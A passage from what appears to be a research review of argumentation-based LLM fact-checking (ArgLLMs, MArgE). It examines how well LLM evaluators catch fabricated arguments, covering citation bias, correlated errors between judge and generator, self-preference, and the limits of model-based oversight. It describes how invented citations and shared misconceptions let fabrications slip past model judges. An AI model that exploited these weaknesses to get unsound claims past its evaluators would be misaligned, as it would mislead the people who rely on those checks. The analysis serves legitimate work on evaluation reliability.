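Both research groups defend their methods on more than accuracy. Freedman and colleagues argue that an ArgLLM performs about as well as step-by-step reasoning, and that people can also trace its verdict to its arguments and contest it. Ng and colleagues make a similar case for MArgE. Neither a majority vote nor a debate with a model as judge lets people do this. In medicine or law, some people might reasonably accept a few more errors if they can find and correct them.

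The most accurate versions are also the hardest to explain. When GPT-4o-mini labels a claim "true", that label usually has more influence than any argument in the tree, and the tree contains no reasons for it. A user who sees that the verdict agrees with most of the listed arguments may conclude that the arguments produced it. With a neutral prior this would be correct, but MArgE is then 13 points less accurate. Showing users the verdict both with the label and with a neutral prior would be a simple safeguard, because they could see when the arguments made no difference.

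It is also unclear how much people benefit from the explanations. Ng and colleagues leave human evaluation of the explanations' quality to future work. Freedman and colleagues planned human evaluations of ArgLLMs but included none in the original experiments.

### Results with newer models

A search turns up no replication of MArgE with 2026 models, but two studies from 2026 test ArgLLMs with newer models on other tasks.

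Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, adapted ArgLLMs to recommend treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They gave the relevant clinical guidelines to two reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. Each model scored nine treatments for 360 invented patients, and the researchers compared the scores with labels based on an oncologist's advice ("recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended").

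When asked directly, gpt-oss-20b matched 87.8% of the labels and Qwen matched 86.3%. With arguments and a neutral prior, gpt-oss-20b matched 86.1% to 86.8% and Qwen matched 83.7% to 86.2%, depending on the prompt, and the models read four to five times as many tokens. However, every ArgLLM version ranked the treatments slightly better than the same model did when asked directly.

Rating the root claim lowered the match rate in all four comparisons, by about two points on average, the opposite of its effect in MArgE. Dejl and colleagues don't explain this result for ArgLLMs. The middle label may contribute, because it requires a score between 0.25 and 0.75. A confident rating of the treatment can push the final score out of that range, while a neutral prior tends to keep it there. The root claim's rating also came from the model that wrote the arguments, so it added no outside knowledge.

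The second study is closer to MArgE because it uses an outside model. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to predict the outcomes of 2,186 real debates and discussions, including court cases, formal debates and Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles. DeepSeek was right 74.4% of the time when asked directly. An ArgLLM with a neutral prior was right 65.7% of the time with one layer of arguments and 64.6% with two, so a newer model did not remove the gap.

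Han and colleagues also built their own system, in which DeepSeek writes arguments from each speaker's perspective and scores them. The root claim's rating comes from Perplexity Decider, a model that outputs probabilities for a fixed set of answers. This system got 78.4%, and Decider alone got 77.0%. With a neutral prior instead, the system got 74.7%.

They then varied which model did the scoring. Replacing DeepSeek's rating of the root claim with Decider's raised accuracy from 75.3% to 78.4%. But when Decider scored the arguments as well, accuracy fell to 76.5%, even though Decider was more accurate than DeepSeek when each predicted outcomes directly. This suggests that the better judge of claims isn't necessarily the better judge of arguments, but the result may not apply to MArgE, because predicting who won a debate is different from checking facts.

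The arguments helped most when Decider's confidence was low. Where its confidence was at least 80%, they corrected 25 of its errors and introduced 33 new ones. The full system got 31 more items right than Decider overall, so the arguments must have produced a net gain of about 39 among the less confident predictions. DF-QuAD would predict this pattern, since a small change in score can reverse the verdict when the root claim starts near 0.5. The result also suggests generating arguments only when the evaluator scores the claim near 0.5, which would take less compute.

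The DF-QuAD formula reached the right verdict 78.4% of the time. When Han and colleagues gave DeepSeek the same arguments, with their relations, their scores and Decider's rating, and asked it for a verdict, it was right 75.1% of the time.

They also tested scoring in fact-checking with documents from the web. ArgRAG, an earlier system, treats each retrieved passage as an argument and gives every argument a base score of 0.5. Replacing these uniform scores with a model's estimates raised accuracy in all six tests, by 0.3 to 4.5 points. But when DeepSeek simply read the passages and answered, it was more accurate than the scored version of ArgRAG in all six tests, by 1.9 to 12.2 points. Freedman and colleagues also found that prompted scores helped only a little in their 2026 experiments.

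## Can the evaluator tell a fabricated argument from a true one?

The experiments with MArgE measure only verdicts. Ng and colleagues had no human labels for the arguments, so nobody knows how many fabrications or sound arguments GPT-4o-mini marked down. They suggest that MArgE might readily discount arguments from a model set up to mislead the others, but they leave that to future work.

### A test that would measure it

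The missing test would be fairly simple. People with access to reference works would label a random sample of the generated arguments as true, fabricated or impossible to verify, without seeing the base scores. They would label relevance separately, because a true argument that has nothing to do with the claim should also get a low score. If "marked down" means a base score of 0.20 or less, the labels give two figures:

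- The *catch rate* is the share of fabricated arguments that the evaluator marks down.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound arguments that it marks down.

An evaluator that scored every argument 0.05 would catch every fabrication but also mark down every true argument, so the catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses both rates to correct the results of model judges. It also allows the rates to differ between groups of outputs, since a judge may do well on one subject and badly on another. GPT-4o-mini's rates on common misconceptions might therefore be a poor estimate of its rates on medical arguments.

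A sample of 1,000 arguments would give a useful estimate. If 200 of them were fabricated and the evaluator caught 80% of those, the margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points.

The test should ideally check the evaluator's reasons too. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) scores judges on the reasons they give, because judges in its task can easily flag the right item for the wrong reason. MArgE's prompt forbids explanations, so researchers would have to change it to collect the evaluator's reasons.

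Having a model write fake arguments on request avoids the labelling but can make the test misleading. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) show this problem in *PARALLAX*, which tests 22 methods for detecting hallucinations on six test sets, using up to twelve open models. In four of the sets, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a hallucinated one, so a detector can succeed by picking up differences in wording. They measured success by the probability that a detector ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random correct answer, where 0.5 is chance. On the HaluEval test set, a simple comparison of wording scored 0.98. Their own detector, DRIFT, scored 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely. DRIFT's drop is stronger evidence than the 0.98, because the formula they print for the wording comparison would give both answers in a pair the same score.

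RAGTruth, where experts marked the errors in freely written answers, was much harder. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, but their table lists one at 0.78 and another at 0.39. Most of the methods read a model's internal activity, so these scores don't predict how well an external evaluator would do. The method closest to an ArgLLM's self-scoring asks the model to rate whether its own answer is true. With Llama 3.3 70B, that method scored 0.55 on RAGTruth and 0.68 on TruthfulQA.

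Anyone who uses the labels to improve the evaluator's prompt should keep some aside for testing. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) adjusted a judge's prompt to match human labels on 540 outputs, then checked it on 108 others. With Kimi as the judge, agreement with the human labels stayed at 0.71 (1 would be perfect), but with DeepSeek it fell from 0.555 to 0.350.

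### Judging from memory

A model can judge a statement using what it learned in training or by comparing the statement with a supplied text. MArgE's evaluator has no such text, so it relies on what it learned in training.

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) gave seven models true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Every claim appeared once without a citation, and the results for these versions roughly measure how well the models judge claims from memory. Another model, Qwen3-8B, used the correct labels to decide whether each response was an error, and the researchers validated its grading against human labels for 1,500 responses.

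In the table, an error on a false claim counts as a miss, and an error on a true claim counts as a false alarm. This is approximate, because a response could accept a true claim and still count as an error for something else in it.

| Model | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.0% | 32.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.6% | 13.0% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 79.0% | 17.6% |
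| Phi-4 Mini | 78.5% | 35.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.1% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.8% | 20.0% |

Llama 3.1 8B, which writes arguments for MArgE, missed about 40% of the false claims, which is a good reason not to let it score its own arguments. GPT 5.4 mini, a much later model of the same class as GPT-4o-mini, missed about half as many. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught slightly more false claims than GPT 5.4 mini, but it also rejected nearly a third of the true ones.

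Most of the false claims in this study were wrong options from multiple-choice exams, which a model can reject if it has learned the right answer. An invented survey has no real version to learn. The evaluator has to rely on the finding conflicting with what it has learned about bats, or on its failure to recognize the survey, which is weak evidence because so many real studies are obscure. Catch rates for invented studies could well be lower than those in the table.

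### Judging against a source

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, compared the two tasks by giving the same judges a text with and without the source it should agree with. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims with human labels, their three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it leaves alone, so guessing would score 0.5.

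Judges without a source flagged bad claims only 13 to 17 percentage points more often than good ones, compared with 55 to 59 points with a source. A more expensive model didn't make up for a missing source, even though the judges' prices differed by a factor of at least ten. On RAGTruth, the most capable judge without the source scored 0.217 on F1, which combines the share of errors a judge finds with the share of its flags that are correct. A mid-tier judge with the source scored 0.336.

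One of their examples shows that a judge can miss an error when it doesn't have the source. The question was how much people typically pay to build a second floor onto their home. The generator replied that the passages it had retrieved were not enough to say, although one of them gave a price range per square foot. A judge that read only the answer missed the error in all three attempts, but flagged it once it could also read the passages.

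This comparison probably makes memory look weaker than it is for MArgE's purposes. Nobody could know from general knowledge what those passages said, but a model may well know something about bats. The invented survey is more like the passages, though, because only the literature can show whether it exists.

A judge may need only a small part of the source. In another of their experiments, the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the judge's ability to find errors. A plausible but wrong document of the same length raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, so the source does have to be the right one. A small model that only checks whether one statement follows from another can sometimes replace a large language model as the judge. In one comparison, it found 92.7% of the errors, against 91.5% for a language model, and made a quarter fewer false complaints.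 It was close to guessing on summaries, which paraphrase their sources.

The paper is a preprint by researchers at a company, Hosho. They recorded their predictions in advance and report that only 32 of the 81 they tested met the standard they had set, so the measurements are more trustworthy than the theory behind them.

Judges can be too strict even when they have a known answer to compare against. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language model and people both graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions that had official answers. They agreed 88.3% of the time. The published counts show that the model rejected about 97% of the answers that people considered wrong, but also 15% of those they considered right. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but incomplete, and nearly all of MArgE's one-sentence arguments are incomplete too.

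### When the evaluator doesn't know the answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can judge answers to questions it can't answer itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions about business and finance, each with a correct answer. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark and collected answers to all 200 from six models. Human experts marked each answer correct or incorrect, and the researchers dropped the 14% on which the experts reached no clear decision.

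Five of the six models then acted as judges. Because they had also answered the questions, the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. The table shows how well the judges agreed with the experts when grading one answer at a time, the setup closest to MArgE's evaluator. Cohen's kappa measures this agreement, with 0 meaning the level expected by chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement.

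| Judge | No reference, judge knew the answer | No reference, judge didn't know | Human reference, judge knew | Human reference, judge didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

Without a correct answer for reference, four of the five judges agreed with the experts at a level much closer to chance on questions they had got wrong themselves. The fifth, Yi 1.5 34B, agreed only weakly with the experts whether or not it had got the question right. Agreement rose sharply when the judges received an answer written by an expert, so the main problem was missing knowledge rather than those questions being harder to grade. With an expert's answer, even Qwen 2.5 7B did better than GPT-4o did without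 one.

The reference has to be correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, average agreement across the five judges was 0.69 when the judges were given a human reference, 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had verified, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with a subtly wrong reference. Unverified references are therefore risky. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4 reference answers that came with the 40 existing questions and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

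A judge can also ignore a good reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with different ones and found that judges often failed to follow a reference that conflicted with what they had learned in training. Overruling a reference is useful when the reference is wrong, and Krumdick and colleagues saw a judge do this correctly, but it defeats the purpose of supplying one when the judge's knowledge is wrong.

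These results support MArgE's use of an external evaluator. On average, the judges accepted more wrong answers when the answers were their own, and the difference was especially large when they had no reference or had written the reference themselves. An external evaluator avoids this problem, but it still has to know the subject. If GPT-4o-mini can't answer the questions in a field, its ratings of other models' arguments there may be little better than chance.

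### Why a fabrication can score well

Language models easily write fluent text, so a fabricated sentence is usually as well written as a true one. The answer about the second floor even sounded responsible, because the generator declined to guess. Specific details such as a year or a number of species also suggest that someone has looked the matter up. The generator may also invent a reference, a problem researchers have studied in some detail.

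GPT-4o-mini itself appears to be vulnerable to invented citations. Khurana and colleagues describe an earlier 2025 study, FalseCite, which added such citations to false claims and found that they increased errors in all three models tested. For GPT-4o-mini, the effect was largest when the citation was related in meaning to the claim, as a generator's invented references usually would be.

Khurana and colleagues found mixed results in newer models when they attached invented authors, venues and years to both true and false claims. On false claims, the citations increased errors by up to 4.6 percentage points for two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini. But they reduced errors by 6.5 to 13.9 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT 5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and had no clear effect on DeepSeek V3.2.

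Invented citations raised error rates on true claims in all seven models, by 3.2 to 22.3 points. GPT 5.4 mini's error rate rose from 17.6% to 37.3% and Claude Haiku's from 32.1% to 47.1%. These two models seem more likely to reject a claim when it has a citation, whether or not the claim is true. As evaluators, they would reject a few more fabricated claims with invented references, but also many more true ones.

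Some of that suspicion may be reasonable, because half of the citations came from a different field than the claim, and objecting to an irrelevant reference is not much of a mistake. But real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by 2.8 to 15.6 points, so invented citations aren't the whole explanation.

The prestige of the supposed source, whether *Nature* or an obscure journal, made almost no difference, but the wording of the invented citation did. Citations that opened the sentence ("According to…") were among the two most harmful formats in five of the seven models, while a bare name and year did the least harm in six. An evaluator's reaction to an argument may therefore depend partly on where the generator put the reference.

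Other studies give the judge a label for the author instead of a citation. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had models compare two pieces of writing, then swapped their labels. Judges preferred text labelled as the work of an expert, followed by a human, a language model and an unknown author. In one creative-writing test, swapping labels shifted verdicts by up to 16% for GPT-4o and 22% for Gemini. GPT-4o also favoured responses dated 2025 over those dated 1950, so it might slightly disfavour a survey from 1974.

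Tests that use artificial cues provide only limited evidence. *Belief in Authority* (2026) reviews experiments from 2024 that inserted fake references or statements such as "I am an expert", and criticises them as unrealistic. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), a model added fake citations and academic jargon to wrong answers and rewrote the correct answers in a casual or hesitant style. If a judge then prefers the wrong answer, the citations may be only part of the reason. Still, the design resembles a real danger for MArgE, where a confident fabrication may compete with a cautious true statement.

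Citations still affect newer models' judgments, but they don't always make the models more likely to accept a claim. Khurana and colleagues tested only small and mid-sized models and left the largest to future work. In their sample, the more capable models were not consistently more resistant to this effect. Gemma 4 31B made the fewest errors without citations, but invented citations still raised its error rate on true claims by 10.2 points.

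### What the error rates mean for 100 arguments

An evaluator's usefulness also depends on how common fabrications are. Suppose 20 of 100 arguments are fabricated, and the evaluator catches 80% of the fabrications but wrongly marks down 10% of the sound arguments.

| | Marked down | Keep their weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

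Fabrications make up 20% of the arguments before scoring, but only about 5% of those that keep their weight. But a third of the marked-down arguments are sound, so a low score doesn't prove that an argument is false.

If only 5 of the 100 arguments were fabricated, the same evaluator would catch 4 of them and mark down 9 or 10 sound ones, so about 70% of its low scores would be mistakes. That share rises as the generators fabricate fewer arguments.

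The assumed rates are also fairly generous. Their balanced accuracy of 0.85 is higher than Kumar and colleagues measured on LLM-AggreFact, even for judges that had the source. Without citations, GPT 5.4 mini marks down fabrications at close to the assumed rate, but it also marks down more sound arguments. With 20 fabrications in 100 arguments, it would mark down about 30, nearly half of them sound. Claude Haiku 4.5 would mark down about 42, roughly 26 of them sound.

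A MArgE tree of depth one for a single claim can contain nine arguments. At the assumed rates, if mistakes were independent, 31% of such trees would contain at least one fabrication that kept its weight, and 53% would contain at least one sound argument that the evaluator had wrongly marked down. The mistakes would probably cluster, because an evaluator that makes the same factual error as the generators is likely to miss several fabrications in the same tree.

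## What if the evaluator shares the generator's mistakes, or no stronger model exists?

An evaluator can judge most arguments correctly and still miss many fabrications, because its overall accuracy also counts the sound arguments. The relevant measure is its accuracy on the statements that the generator got wrong.

Suppose again that 20 of 100 arguments are fabricated and the evaluator judges 90 of the 100 correctly. The harm depends on which ten it misjudges.

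| Evaluator's ten mistakes | Fabrications that keep their weight | Sound arguments marked down | Arguments that keep their weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the generator's | 2 | 8 | 74 |
| All on fabrications | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| All on sound arguments | 0 | 10 | 70 |

The evaluator is 90% accurate in every row, but five times as many fabrications pass when all its mistakes fall on them as when its mistakes are independent. An evaluator that approved every claim would still be 80% accurate.

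Shared mistakes are also hard to notice. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the share of outputs a judge approves as the share of good outputs times the rate at which it approves them, plus the same product for bad outputs. Suppose 80% of the generator's arguments are sound. If the evaluator's mistakes are independent of the generator's, the share it approves is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If all its mistakes fall on fabrications, the share is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, and anyone who relied on its approvals would think that 90% of the arguments were sound.

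### How often do models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

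On Helm, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%. Almost every pair of models was above the random rate. In a separate test, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and their errors relative to human ratings were also correlated.

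Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, whichever company made them. On Helm, the published regression implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both missed. For one pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, the figure was 99.87%, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. An evaluator from another company may therefore still share the generator's mistakes.

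These figures only cover questions that both models got wrong, so they don't directly give the share of mistakes an evaluator would miss. Suppose an evaluator would get 40% of the generator's missed questions wrong. If the two models give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, the evaluator accepts 24% of the generator's wrong answers. If they agree only at the random rate of 33%, it accepts 13%.

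The researchers also used the most accurate Helm model from each provider as a judge. The judge counted an answer as correct if it matched its own. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same provider. MArgE also uses a stronger model to rate weaker ones, so shared mistakes would tend to make its evaluator too lenient.

### Measuring similarity

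Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied whether judges favour models that resemble them. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers needed a measure that corrects for this. They call it CAPA, for "chance adjusted probabilistic agreement", and calculate it in three steps:

1. *Observed agreement* is the probability that the two models choose the same option. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the models give to each option, add up the products, and then average over all questions.
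2. *Expected agreement* is what two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach. If the models give the right option average probabilities of *p* and *q*, and each question has *k* options, it is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)/(*k* − 1).
3. CAPA is (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and are always certain of their answers. Their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, CAPA is 0.147/0.347, or about 0.42. A value of 0 would mean they agree no more than unrelated models would. An older measure, error consistency, counts two different wrong answers as agreement, but CAPA does not.

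Nine open models then judged free-text answers by 39 models to questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam-style test. Like MArgE's evaluator, the judges weren't given the correct answers. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.84 with CAPA. Part of this is legitimate, since accurate models deserve high scores and also tend to resemble a capable judge. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.45 for the four judges with at least 32 billion parameters, and 0.60 to 0.65 for the five smaller ones.

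For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama got 51% correct on the multiple-choice version of the test, compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable, even when the models came from different developers. They don't claim to have shown that similarity causes favouritism, and all their similarity figures come from multiple-choice questions.

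### Newer evidence on shared mistakes

Studies from 2026 mostly find that judges' errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that more accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent errors, and that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same provider. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole test.

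*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of judge, and counted disagreements with human raters as errors. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and errors stayed correlated when the researchers used each vendor's higher tier. The researchers could not determine how much of this pattern came from shared training, unstated rating conventions or disagreement among the raters.

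*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) seems to contradict the other results. It found that three leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, made largely different errors when judging whether outputs met given criteria. The average overlap between their sets of errors was only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. This is encouraging, because most of one model's mistakes were not shared by another, but it doesn't show that the errors were independent. If overlap means shared errors as a fraction of all the errors two models make, two judges that were each wrong on a random 28% of items would also overlap by about 16%.

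The type of fabrication probably matters as well. Multiple-choice questions offer every model the same few wrong answers, some of them tempting, so they are good at revealing common misconceptions. If a generator invents a 1974 survey showing that bats are blind, however, GPT-4o-mini is unlikely to have learned about the same survey, but it may accept it if it has learned that bats are blind. Shared mistakes are therefore most dangerous when a fabrication supports a misconception that many models have learned. TruthfulClaim, which contains common misconceptions, would be a good place to look for such cases.

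### Judges that prefer model-written text

An evaluator can also favour an argument because of how it is written. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that training a model to reason at length can strengthen this bias. The bias makes a model worse at checking its own work and that of models from the same family.

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, found a broader preference for text written by language models. They took 550 pairs of essays from 140 *New York Times* debates. Each pair made the same main argument, but a person had written one essay and a model the other. Six automatic evaluators compared them:

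| Evaluator | Debates in which it favoured the model's essay |
|---|---|
| Two reward models trained on human preferences | 100% each |
| Two general methods of judging with a language model | 89.3% and 89.5% |
| A language model scoring argument quality | 96.2% |
| A reward model for creative writing | 50.7% (no significant preference) |

A reward model is trained to predict which text people would prefer. Ng and colleagues describe MArgE's scoring as "in a reward model style", although the scorer, GPT-4o-mini, is a general-purpose model following a prompt. The evaluators' preference for the model's version was weaker when they compared only a one-sentence summary of each main argument, which is closer in length to MArgE's arguments. The two general reward models then favoured the model's version in 84.3% and 77.5% of debates.

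*Argument Collapse* did not measure factual accuracy, so these results show a bias toward a certain kind of writing, not that the evaluators accept false statements. This bias may do little harm in MArgE, because models write all the arguments and any advantage for model-written text applies to both sides. It matters more when a person contests a verdict by adding an argument in their own words. If an evaluator scored that argument lower than a model's version with the same content, the system would be harder to correct.

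A factual error does harm even when every argument is written in the same style. Researchers could separate factual errors from style bias by changing only the wording or only the facts. If they reworded the argument about fruit bats without changing its facts and the score fell, the evaluator would be responding to style. If they replaced the survey's invented result with a real one, kept the rest of the wording, and the score stayed the same, the evaluator would be unable to distinguish the invented result from the real one.

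The same study found that the evaluators also tended to prefer arguments that appeared in several essays over those that appeared only once. Arguments are often common because they are good, but popular misconceptions are common too, and few people would mention evidence as specific as the recordings from bat retinas.

### Does the evaluator need to be different, or stronger?

Ng and colleagues claim that an external evaluator reduces systematic bias, which is reasonable for biases specific to individual generators. But an external evaluator can't remove a bias that nearly all models share, and the evidence on correlated errors suggests there are many such biases.

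MArgE's published results don't show how much the two models' errors overlap. Llama got 29.0% of the TruthfulClaim claims wrong, and GPT-4o-mini got 19.8% wrong. GPT-4o-mini would repeat about 20% of Llama's mistakes if their errors were independent, and 68% if it erred only on claims that Llama also got wrong. The models' individual answers would show the actual figure for claims, though perhaps not for arguments.

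Neither MArgE's experiments nor Wadhwa and colleagues' separate the benefit of a different model from that of a stronger one. An experiment that did would keep a set of Llama's arguments fixed and change only the evaluator:

| | About as strong as the generator | Clearly stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Same family | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
| Different family | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |

Comparing Llama-3.1-8B with Mistral-7B would show the benefit of using a different model, since the two are about equally accurate on TruthfulClaim (71.0% and 70.2%). Comparing the two Llama models would show the benefit of using a stronger one. Qwen2.5-72B would show whether combining the two gives a larger benefit, provided the researchers first checked that it was about as accurate as the large Llama model on these subjects. Each comparison would measure the share of fabrications each evaluator catches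 at the same false-alarm rate, since verdict accuracy could improve for other reasons.

Existing studies suggest that an evaluator is more useful when it is stronger and when it differs from the generator. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that models that are better at solving problems are generally better at checking solutions. It also found that checking by a model from another family was often more useful than checking by one from the same family, and that a model gained little from checking its own work. Strength probably matters more for factual arguments, because an evaluator that has never learned a fact can't use it, however different its training was. Krumdick and colleagues found that model judges were much worse at grading answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves.

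### When the generator is already a leading model

MArgE can use a stronger evaluator because its generators are small. If a leading model writes the arguments, the evaluator must be the same model, another model of similar strength, or a weaker one.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested these options on a related task. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Claude, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two older Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, reviewed them. Across 900 review sessions, a single review by GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than one by Claude in a new session. The weakest reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

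Combining different models helped more. One review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 didn't find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair, so Song concludes that the experiment doesn't show whether the gain came from using a different model or a capable one. The study is a single-author preprint, and its records of Claude's reviews don't include the raw output.

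Tests that use planted errors may also understate the value of a different reviewer, because a planted error isn't necessarily one that Claude would have made. A fabricated argument comes from the generator itself, and if it reflects something the generator has wrongly learned, the generator is likely to approve it again.

An evaluator weaker than the generator is likely to underestimate it, because the evaluator can't recognise a correct statement about something it doesn't know. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved this for an extreme case. Suppose a judge rates several models on true-or-false questions by comparing their answers with its own, and every model correctly answers all the questions that the judge does, plus some more. The judge got those extra questions wrong, so it counts the models' correct answers to them as mistakes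 and gives the best model the lowest score. In an argument tree, a generator that knew more about bat retinas than the evaluator could lose influence for the same reason.

### How many human labels can a judge save?

Even if a judge isn't reliable enough to replace people, it might reduce how many arguments they need to label to estimate how often a generator fabricates. Dorner and colleagues analysed how much work this could save. The judge rates a large number of outputs, and people label a small random sample of the same kind. Correcting the judge's overall average by the average difference between the human and judge ratings in that sample removes the judge's bias, but the correction is uncertain because the sample is small.

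The saving depends on the correlation between the judge's ratings and the human labels, ρ. With unlimited ratings from the judge, each human label can be worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used without a judge. The main result makes three assumptions:

- Both the human labels and the judge's ratings are simply "right" or "wrong".
- The judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right.
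- People label a random sample, and the method of estimation is unbiased and treats the ratings as a black box.

Under these conditions, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision. Matching the precision of 1,000 human labels would still take at least 500, however many outputs the judge rated.

If 80% of the arguments are sound, an evaluator that approves all of them agrees with the human labels 80% of the time, but its ratings don't distinguish sound arguments from unsound ones. A judge's agreement rate therefore means little unless it exceeds the share of the generator's arguments that are sound.

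The limit is higher when the evaluator is stronger than the generator, because the second assumption is then false. If the evaluator makes ε times as many mistakes as the generator, where ε is less than 1, the limit rises to 2/ε. In the example with 100 arguments, the generator makes 20 mistakes and the evaluator 10, so ε is 0.5 and the limit is 4. The actual factor is lower, at about 2.1 if the mistakes are independent and 1.8 if all the evaluator's mistakes fall on fabrications. Shared mistakes therefore make the evaluator less useful for measuring fabrication as well as for catching it.

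A better generator makes the condition harder to meet. If 5 of the 100 arguments were fabricated, an evaluator that was 90% accurate would make more mistakes than the generator, and the limit of two would apply again. If their mistakes were independent, the actual factor would be 1.3.

In tests on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. It was below two even when GPT-4 judged Llama-3-70B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its "right" or "wrong" verdicts consistently increased the saving, raising it slightly above two when Llama-3.1-405B judged Llama-3-70B. Graded labels could help in the same way if the evaluator used the full range of grades.

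The result is about estimates of how often a model is right, so it doesn't limit how much an evaluator of similar strength could improve individual verdicts. It also assumes that judging is about as hard as answering. An evaluator with a reliable source, like those Kumar and colleagues gave their judges, could be more accurate than a generator working from memory, even if the evaluator isn't a stronger model.

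## How can the scores be made more trustworthy?

An evaluator may overrate a fabricated claim because it lacks the relevant knowledge, nobody has compared its scores with known facts, or no other check catches its mistakes. Researchers have tried giving the models reference documents, using labelled examples to set score cut-offs, adding further checks, and letting people correct the result. Ng and colleagues tested none of these in MArgE, so the evidence comes from related systems.

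### Working from retrieved documents

Kumar and colleagues showed that judges find many more errors when they can read a relevant source, which retrieval can supply automatically. Gorur and colleagues added retrieval to ArgLLMs to predict future events. They turned questions from two forecasting websites into claims, 2,923 from Good Judgment Open and 388 from Metaculus. For each claim, they retrieved related news from *The New York Times* or *The Guardian*.

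One of their designs checks a claim using only what it retrieves. With *The Guardian* as the source, it works like this:

1. GPT-4o-mini writes five search queries about the claim.
2. The system sends the queries to the newspaper's article database and collects the abstracts it returns.
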